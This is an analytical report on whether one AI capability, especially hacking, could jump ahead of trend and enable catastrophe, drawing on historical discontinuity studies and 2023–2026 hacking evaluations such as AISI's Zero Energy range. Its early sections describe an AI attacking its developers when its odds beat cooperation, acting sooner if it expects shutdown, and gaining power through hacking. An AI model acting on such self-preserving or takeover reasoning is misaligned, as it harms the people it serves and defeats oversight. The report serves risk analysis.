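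Intent may have mattered more than anything else a dangerous capability needs to cause a catastrophe. Sotala writes that the Soviet Union could produce about 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year, and that American and Russian nuclear weapons could probably kill most of humanity. He concludes that the values of the people in key positions prevented such disasters, since causing them would not have taken superhuman ability. Bostrom notes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Most people with the means to cause a catastrophe have not wanted to, but a tool that supplies expertise to anyone who asks could help those who want to and have so far lacked the means.

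An AI system might also have harmful goals itself. Sotala uses a simplified model by Carl Shulman, in which a rational system attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

Here P is the system's chance of success and U is the value it places on each outcome. If success is worth 100, failure 0 and continued cooperation 20, the system attacks only when its chance of success exceeds 20%. If it expects its developers to shut it down soon, cooperation may be worth only 5, and it attacks when its chance exceeds 5%. A system under threat might therefore act on a much weaker advantage than a secure one.

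An AI system that causes a catastrophe on its own needs more abilities than one that a person misuses, because it must form goals, plan and act with little help. Sotala accepts that an attack may require additional abilities. For example, a system that depends on the human economy for electricity would need some way to rebuild what it destroyed, unless its goals did not require it to survive. The argument that one dangerous capability is enough is stronger when a human attacker supplies the other abilities.

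### Skills that rise together

Another objection is that dangerous skills depend on the same general abilities, so no single skill jumps while the others don't. The best-documented case gives this some support, because Claude Mythos Preview's lead in hacking was not clearly larger than its lead in general ability.

Even if AI skills rise together, a crisis can occur in a single domain because danger thresholds differ. For example, if hacking and biological skills both rise from 60 to 70 on some common scale, and defences fail at 65 in hacking and 80 in biology, only hacking becomes dangerous. This scenario requires only general progress and one poorly defended domain, so its conditions are easier to meet than a sudden jump in one capability relative to the others.

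The objection is stronger against the idea that the rest of the world would look unchanged while one danger appeared. If AI's hacking skill improves with its general ability, its programming, research and planning probably improve too, and defenders can use those skills.

One skill might also lead to others. Bostrom suggests that an AI system with strong AI research skills could build itself social skills. A reader in the same group proposed that a system could get money through hacking or economic productivity, then use it with human-level social skills to recruit AI researchers. If these conversions worked quickly, a jump in one domain would be the first stage of a general takeoff. Some would probably work better than others, since stealing money is much easier than turning it into a research breakthrough.

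### Defenders with the same tools

Tools that are better for attack are often better for defense too, as Anthropic says of Mythos Preview. In the calculation above, if defenders stopped nine in ten attempts, they would cancel a tenfold rise in each attempt's chance of success and bring the overall risk back from 65% to about 10%.

To prevent a catastrophe, defenders have to notice the danger, acquire the tools to counter it and put them to use. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that if AI systems speed up AI research, governments may fail to recognise emerging threats in weapons and cyberattacks and miss the chance to prepare. The warning is about a broad acceleration, but governments may also be slow to recognise the threat from a jump in a single capability.

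Defensive tools also help only those who use them. Sotala's chapter cites studies that found vast numbers of industrial control systems, including some in banks and hospitals, connected directly to the internet with no protection. The owners could have recognised this risk without more capable AI. In biology, production and distribution are often the slow steps, so Yudkowsky's vaccine example is a reason to doubt that defenders would gain as much as attackers there.

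Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when someone discovers a dangerous technique and closing when protection becomes reasonably affordable. If no protection is possible, which he thinks may be true of nuclear explosions, the world stays vulnerable. The reply that defenders gain the same tool therefore works well as a claim that the vulnerability eventually closes, but anyone relying on it for safety in the meantime also needs to know how long the vulnerability lasts.

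Society can sometimes defend itself by giving up whatever is under attack. Members of the reading group discussed a hypothetical AI system that trades shares so well that it collects a large part of the world's wealth. One reader replied that governments would shut the stock markets, or make buyers sign for their shares in person, rather than allow it. A city can't give up its water supply, though it may be able to run parts of the system without computers.

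### How bad each domain could get

Comparing worst cases requires some care, because writers mean very different things by "catastrophe".

| Work | What counts |
|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2019 | Death of 15% of humanity (about 1.2 billion people today), or world output down by more than half for over a decade |
| Sotala, 2018 | Serious harm on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths |
| Chin, 2025 | Widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order |
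| Dubber and Lazar, 2025 | Enormous losses from an event of low or unknown probability, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the lower end |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Ze Shen Chin, 2025) and *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) set lower thresholds for a catastrophe than Sotala does. The tsunami killed more than 200,000 people, so Sotala's minimum is up to fifty times that toll.

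**Biology** could cause the most harm of the three domains because a contagious agent can keep spreading after the attack. It is the only one where a single success by a small group could plausibly meet Sotala's definition, and perhaps Bostrom's. Attackers still need materials and laboratory work, and Chin wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet credibly claimed that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons. A pandemic is also hard to limit to chosen targets. Sotala notes that it threatens the whole species, so anyone who depends on the rest of the economy has a reason to hold back, and the most likely users are people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

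**Persuasion** is harder to rank because it injures nobody by itself, and the harm depends on who is persuaded. Sotala observes that a manipulator might need to influence only one person if that person were a head of state. His evidence that AI could do this was thin. He cited a study in which software predicted personality from Facebook activity more accurately than people's friends did, which doesn't show that software could persuade someone to start a war. He also cited press claims, which he noted were disputed, that the marketing firm Cambridge Analytica had influenced votes in 2016. Chin reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes harmful manipulation among its systemic risks, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves it out of the threats on which its members agree. Manipulation may do most of its damage by providing something other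 attacks need, such as an insider with access.

The sharpest dispute is about hacking. Dubber and Lazar argue that autonomous military hacking agents could cause a catastrophe long before anyone builds a superintelligence. They compare the damage from a robot weapon that escapes human control to an industrial accident, because the robot runs out of fuel and ammunition, whereas escaped software can copy itself and keep going. They also expect states to aim hacking agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilian life is a way to coerce an enemy, so an agent that escaped would already be directed at the most harmful targets.

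Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that the mainstream view is calmer, and that cybersecurity researchers tend to treat AI as a gradual help to both attackers and defenders. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent, and they called independent decision-making in the last stage of an attack the weakest link. Past cyberattacks had also been far from catastrophic when Sotala wrote. The WannaCry malware of 2017 infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health services. An attack on the Ukrainian grid cut power to roughly half the homes in a region of about 1.3 million people. He knew of no cyberattack that had directly contributed to a death.

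Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. A long failure of power and water across a large country could plausibly kill as many people as the tsunami, which would count as a catastrophe for Dubber and Lazar and perhaps for Chin. For hacking alone to kill ten million people, services would have to fail in many places at once and stay down until people ran out of water, food or medicine. Neither of the attacks Sotala described came near that. Deleted data can often be restored from copies, but hackers can also break machinery, which takes longer to replace. The Stuxnet malware, for example, damaged industrial centrifuges. Dubber and Lazar recommend analogue backups for essential services. The death toll would depend heavily on how long repairs took and whether staff could run the pumps and power stations by hand until then.

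## How often past technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

The argument that one dangerous capability could be enough assumes that a single ability can rise quickly while everything else stays near its trend. The history of technology offers a partial test of this. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers at AI Impacts studied past jumps to get a starting estimate of how likely AI is to make one.

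### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

The researchers went looking for jumps and did not sample technologies at random. They collected about ninety suggestions from friends, from readers, from questions they posted on Facebook and Quora, and from Google Images, where they searched for graphs with abrupt rises. They also advertised rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples, as Hsu (2015) reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. For each suggestion they needed a measure with usable historical data, and they left many out because they found none. They ended with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, book production and chess programs. (One of their summaries also gives the number as 37.)

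They measured how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record was. They assumed the trend was either linear or exponential, leaning towards exponential when the data were ambiguous, and used the average rate between two dates rather than fitting a curve through every point. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve used for the past trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships, which stood in for ships in general. But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

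For this reason a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls those that did *robust*. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but the researchers suspected they lacked records of earlier machines, so neither jump counts as robust.

### Fifteen clear jumps

Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events that caused large, robust jumps.

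| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
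| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

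AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) adds five moderate, robust discontinuities: the warship HMS *Warrior* in 1860, the Eiffel Tower in 1889, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft in 1956, pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in 2009. Another 48 events put some trend at least ten years ahead, but the jumps were smaller or the earlier trends were too unclear to be confident about the jump.

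Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large, robust jump. These jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points but accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

Progress also often sped up after a jump. Grace counted 15 trends whose pace changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. But after five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Grace described the link between jumps and faster growth as a quick observation that someone should check.

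### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest historical case of a sudden rise in destructive power. An explosive's *relative effectiveness* is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match the destructive power of one kilogram of that explosive. Over about a thousand years, the relative effectiveness of chemical explosives rose from roughly 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500.

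The rise from 0.5 to 2 was two doublings in a thousand years, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more doublings, which would need some 5,600 years at that pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses its own data and gives about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 with a straight-line trend or without the early gunpowder figure. All of these estimates imply a large jump.

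By contrast, AI Impacts concluded that nuclear weapons were probably not surprisingly cheap explosives at first. It estimates that an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for TNT and $5,600 for ammonium nitrate. Spreading the cost of developing the bomb and building the factories over the first nine bombs raises the figure to about $111,000 per ton. The evidence is weak, because the conventional prices date from around 1920 and cover only the explosive material, whereas the nuclear figures cover the whole bomb. Without a longer series of prices, the researchers could not measure a jump in cost.

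A general would care more about how much area an attack destroys and what it costs to deliver than about either measure. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a 20-kiloton bomb flattens about as much ground as 740 well-spaced one-ton bombs. If a bomber carries ten one-ton bombs, a single plane with a 20-kiloton bomb replaces about 74 planes. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) makes a similar point without the numbers. Planes and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they dropped, so the cost of delivering an attack may have fallen abruptly even though the cost of the explosive did not.

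Technology in general did not surge at the same time. AI Impacts found no jump in telecommunications or particle accelerators in those years, and the only one in airspeed records came in 1956. But the war sped up some other military fields. The V-2 rocket put the altitude record 120 years ahead of its trend in 1942, though this jump was not robust. The nuclear case therefore fits the definition of a local discontinuity well and shows that dangerous local discontinuities are possible.

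The earlier trend in explosives was no guide to nuclear weapons because they use nuclear reactions, which release far more energy than chemical ones. Only a few years before the first bombs, most physicists thought such weapons were impossible. Once governments took the idea seriously, the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to build them.

### The telegraph

The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of similar size, but it added no destructive power. Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. For a 140-character message, it was over two thousand years ahead of the trend.

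As with nuclear weapons, whether the cable was a jump depends on what a person wanted to do. It could have given a merchant sending a one-line price an enormous advantage that summer, but a ship would still have been faster for a message longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also worked for only about a month, and the next working one took another eight years, mostly because the project lacked support.

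### Sempere's survey of fifty technologies

Because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, its 32% is at best an upper bound for technology in general. For *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, including those in printing, aviation and radar, so by his count 24% of the technologies had a big jump.

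Sempere's standard for a "big" jump was looser than AI Impacts' standard for a "large and robust" one. He guessed that a third of his twelve big cases would pass the stricter test, or 4 of the 50 technologies. As a rough check, a commenter from AI Impacts noted that the group had studied seven of the twelve and found large, robust jumps in three. If the same share held for all twelve, about five of the 50 would qualify, or 10%.

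Sempere then estimated how long a technology takes to make its first big jump, counting from 1750 or from its invention if that came later, and excluding printing. The average was 88 years, which he took to mean about a 1% chance per year for a technology that jumps at some point, and about 0.1% per year for one chosen at random. AI Impacts also found 0.1% per year for large, robust jumps, but some of its trends run for thousands of years, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

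These numbers rest on one person's quick judgements. Sempere's *Added techprior database* (2020) marks the transistor as only a "maybe", although it is one of his twelve big jumps. The fifty technologies include the perpetual motion machine, which has made no progress and so lowers the rate a little. Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many.

One reader thought the exercise was of little use for AI risk, because with enough hindsight you can draw a smooth curve through almost anything. They suggested asking instead whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond to them, such as the Aztecs when large European ships arrived. In reply, Sempere gave the example of radar, which improved through several versions during the Second World War. Its progress might look smooth to an engineer, but German submarines became much less effective after the Allies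 deployed it.

### Jumps in measures that few people cared about

The most important objection to using this history as a guide to AI is that jumps occur mainly where few people are trying to make progress. If many people are searching for improvements, they should find each small one as soon as it becomes possible, leaving no large gain to find all at once. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but its shells were small, its aim was poor and its barrel wore out quickly. Its purpose was apparently to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

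AI Impacts' numbers support the objection. The researchers separated features, which are desirable but not the main point of an activity, from measures of performance or overall value. For example, ship size is a feature, and cotton ginned per worker per day is a measure of performance. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. None of the six trends in product performance had a large jump.

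The comparison is weaker than it looks because several trends measure the same objects. Two trends in warship size and four in the height of structures account for at least 37 of the study's 88 jumps, and a single pyramid or tower can appear in several of the height trends. Nuclear weapons also fit the objection poorly. Armies cared about explosive power per weight, and many people had worked on explosives, but nobody had looked to nuclear physics for an improvement because hardly anyone knew it could provide one.

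If dangerous abilities are mostly a side effect of AI companies' work on other skills, the objection implies gradual progress overall with occasional jumps in those abilities. It would be a better reason to expect smooth progress in hacking if developers, armies and security firms invested heavily in hacking itself.

### What the record implies for one AI capability

A naive calculation from the base rate of 0.1% per trend per year gives about a 3% chance that at least one of hacking, persuasion and biological design makes a large jump within ten years. Sempere thought AI more prone to jumps than most technologies. He guessed a 30% chance that AI is the kind of technology that makes a large, robust jump and, if it is, a 2% chance of a jump each year, which gives a 5% to 6% chance over ten years. He admitted he had no principled way of choosing these numbers.

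But these are the chances of a jump worth at least a century of progress, which makes little sense as a standard in a field as fast as AI. Nuclear weapons improved on chemical explosives more than two-thousandfold. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so a model that improved on its predecessor by the same factor would be only about 4.4 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts would not have counted that as even a moderate jump, which had to be at least ten years ahead. To be that far ahead, a model would need to complete tasks nearly 50 million times as long as its predecessor could.

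A reader of Sempere's post made a similar calculation for money. If a secret American project spent about $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, it would be slightly less than four years ahead of the spending trend. Neither of the two AI trends that AI Impacts studied, image recognition and chess, had a jump of ten years. That is weak evidence that AI progress is smooth, since even a spectacular advance would probably have fallen short of ten years.

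The record therefore doesn't show how often a capability gets seven months ahead of its trend, which is roughly where Epoch AI estimates Claude Mythos Preview to be in hacking. Answering that would require knowing how often gains of every size occur, including small ones, and Grace listed this among the questions she had not answered. Many of the old data series are too sparse to settle it. The data on book production, for example, come at intervals of fifty or a hundred years.

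Only two of the ten large, robust jumps, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles, clearly made war more dangerous, and both needed the resources of a state. None of the 38 trends measures hacking, persuasion or biological weapons. Two cases are too few to show how often a jump in a dangerous ability leads to a disaster, or how long defenders usually have to respond.

The missile case does suggest how forecasters might see a jump coming. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can only cross an ocean if it is travelling extremely fast. Rockets improved for years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because none could go far enough until 1957. The first one that could was bound to beat aircraft by a huge margin, and it cut the time from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that someone who tracked rocket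 speeds separately, rather than only the record, could have predicted this, since rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds.

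## What tests of hacking ability show from 2023 to December 2026

Testers of AI hacking have kept separate records of individual skills and complete attacks. AISI has done so since 2023, first by asking chat models questions, then with capture-the-flag challenges, and later with whole simulated networks, as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes.

In the spring of 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner tasks, and before April 2025 no model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag task. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) on each of its harder challenges, so the 73% figure applies to an agent that can work at length.

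### How fast AISI's time horizons grew

AISI also estimates a time horizon from a narrow set of hacking tasks. According to CyberScoop, it uses a success rate of 80%.

AISI first estimated that the horizon doubles every eight months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 each year. Its revised estimate for the period since late 2024 is 4.7 months, which multiplies it by about 5.9 each year. Over the five months from November to April, the horizon would grow by about half at the first rate and double at the second, so a model that doubled the November horizon would have been well ahead of the first trend but in line with the second.

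Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they represent a new, faster trend. The tasks behind these estimates test narrow skills, and AISI also wanted to know whether models could combine them.

### The Last Ones

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The network is small and weakly defended, and AISI left a route through it for models to find. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

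Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished all of them. An early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished all 32 in three of its ten runs, becoming the first model to do so. In May 2026, AISI reported results for the stronger version that Anthropic had given to its partners. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports them alongside those for GPT-5.5.

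| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, released version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the later one would still get six or more of the nine successes on The Last Ones by chance about 18% of the time, and all three successes on Cooling Tower about 11% of the time. The later version did better on both ranges, so a real improvement is likely, but ten runs per version on each range are too few to show how large it was.

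A higher token limit would probably have helped all the leading models. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that point. But the ranges were easier than a real attack because the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

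### How Epoch AI combined the tests

No single one of these tests gives a trend for hacking as a whole, so Epoch AI built its Cyber-ECI. Like Epoch AI's general index, it estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so models don't all need to have taken the same tests. The scores come from AISI's charts, public leaderboards and AI companies' safety reports. Most of the tests measure whether a model can build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and only one deals with defence.

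Some tests contain tasks that nobody could pass, and Epoch AI adjusted for this. For example, ExploitGym gives models 898 real software flaws and asks them to write an exploit for each that runs code of the attacker's choice. Its developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch AI treated 65%, or about 584 flaws, as a full score. A model that exploits 292 flaws scores 50% rather than 33%. Epoch AI found that setting the full score at any share of the flaws from 50% up gave much the same index.

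Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight line that fits scores since early 2025 (90% interval three to thirteen months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval one to five). The intervals overlap between three and five months, so Mythos Preview appears to be further ahead on the index, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four tests: AISI's ranges, ExploitGym, a similar test called ExploitBench, and a test on financial contracts that run as computer code. Anthropic made the last test itself, and Mythos Preview exploited every contract in it.

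The index probably understates the model's ability, because Epoch AI couldn't include its three successful runs on Cooling Tower. AISI had not published the average number of steps the model completed there.

### Building exploits and finding flaws

Critics of Anthropic's claims correctly pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. But some of those scores came from the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and both models scored near the maximum on several of the tests. A gap appeared when testers ran the released version on harder tests. Critics also noted that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, but that is evidence about the model's effects rather than its hacking skill.

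The sceptics' case is stronger for finding flaws. Anthropic had claimed a leap in that skill too, but in June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no public test of it that was hard enough to measure further improvement. The number of flaws that Anthropic's partners reported rose steeply, but Anthropic had offered them up to $100 million of free use, so the extra spending may explain much of the rise.

The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This is some evidence that the ability was already widespread, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, had already run several AI scanners on their code when they tried Mythos Preview. It found one flaw of low severity and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence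 that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. But curl is one of the hardest tests available, because its maintainers had already fixed the flaws that earlier scanners found.

Other partners were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services, reported that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. These companies received free use of the model, so they are not entirely neutral.

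Anthropic's own tests also suggest that the two skills advanced by different amounts. In a test of how often a model finds a flaw that crashes a program, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 61.5% of the time and Mythos Preview 76.7%. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, they scored 16.6% and 29.2%, a much larger proportional gap. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. This could matter a great deal in practice because security teams spend much of their time checking reports.

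### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

CyScenarioBench comes from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, and its later results cover models other than the Mythos models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol, released that July. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

The largest gain came on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real, current software and hardware. Irregular does not plant flaws in them, so a model may have to find one that nobody knows about.

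| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
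| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but its predictions were not very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Elite was the only level at which neither model solved any challenges. Irregular described the result as a "sharp increase", which is fair for the total, but most of the Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved.

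GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system and one on an up-to-date mobile device. Another was in a browser, but Irregular had turned off a standard layer of protection, so that flaw alone would not have compromised a normal browser. Irregular reported the flaws to those responsible for the affected products and withheld the details. Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

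The scores for evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, barely changed. If this result is typical, an attacker using GPT-6 Astra would be much better at getting into systems than one using GPT-5.6 Sol, but only slightly better at staying hidden.

### Zero Energy

AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon no longer distinguish between the best models. It then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped to build it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, reviewed the design and, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, found no complete route to the target.

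The network has separate parts for the company's offices, management systems and research. Its protections include a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each computer for attacks. The models started with a network connection but no login details, and their objective was to gain administrative control of the research part. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they received this objective and nothing else.

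AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No success | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

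A computing fault unrelated to the test cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some press coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that building a test and passing it are different tasks. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy.

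Larger token budgets do not explain the success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI allowed for each run on The Last Ones in April. AISI was most struck that the models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had never seen this behaviour in its ranges.

AISI had forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra came out almost four months before the end of that year, so the result was at least that much earlier than AISI expected. However, an expert's forecast is not the same as a trend, and the range turned out to be easier than the one AISI had made its forecast about.

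The reason was a mistake in the network's configuration that let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the network's external machines. They therefore started as if an attacker had already broken in. AISI calls this "a position of assumed compromise" in a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results therefore show how well the models can move through a protected network, but very little about whether they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

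Several other conditions favoured the models. AISI tested them without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and no human or AI team was watching the network or responding to attacks. One of the standard protections in Windows was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. The absence of defenders probably mattered most, because Irregular had found almost no progress in evasion, and a competent security team would have a long time to notice a model that takes 15 hours to cross a network.

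Other conditions made the test harder for the models. They had no internet access or human guidance, and better software around them or a larger budget could have improved their results. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different prompting, so its failures do not prove that it lacked the skill. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems, real users or forgotten old machines, which gives an attacker fewer places to get lost but also fewer ways in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That description fits what the models can do in such a simulation, but their chances against a real company with a security team could be lower.

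Peter Haigh of the NCSC took a position between the two. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the weak security the NCSC often encounters. But he said the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

### Hacking compared with general ability

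The jump is local to hacking only if hacking moved further ahead of its trend than general ability did. On Epoch AI's general index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of 17 points in thirteen months, compared with about 15 at the trend rate of 14 points a year. If GPT-5 was on the trend, GPT-6 Astra was less than two months ahead of it, which is within the noise of the index.

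| Measure | Model | Time ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-ECI | Mythos Preview | About 7 months (3 to 13) |
| Cyber-ECI | GPT-5.5 | About 3 months (1 to 5) |
| Anthropic's version of the general index | Mythos Preview | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | GPT-6 Astra | Under 2 months |

Much of the argument about whether AI stayed "on trend" in 2026 comes from people using different rows of this table. Epoch AI's general index shows nothing unusual, while the Cyber-ECI shows hacking ability running ahead. These results are consistent, since a sudden jump in hacking ability alone would produce both.

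No model in the table has scores on both of Epoch AI's indices. Mythos Preview's only general score comes from Anthropic's version of the general index, and by that score its hacking ability was only two months further ahead than its general ability. GPT-6 Astra had a small general lead, but it has no Cyber-ECI score to compare with that. Irregular's results and Zero Energy suggest that its lead in hacking was much larger, but neither gives a figure.

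AISI leans towards the view that hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in areas such as autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, AI should also have improved in other fields that draw on those skills.

Scores on some tests of other abilities rose quickly. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the model's scores on three very difficult tests as perfect. One was FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems that take most mathematicians several weeks each. OpenAI's own figure for that test is 98%, but even that is far above the best score of about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve completely, the best score was about 0.5% in March 2026. In September,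 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra under its standard conditions.

The evidence fits a jump across several fields with checkable answers better than a jump in hacking alone. Mathematics, puzzles and hacking all have answers that a developer can check quickly, so they suit the same kind of training. The general index covers a wider mix of tests and rose much less abruptly.

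### Break, trend, threshold or artefact

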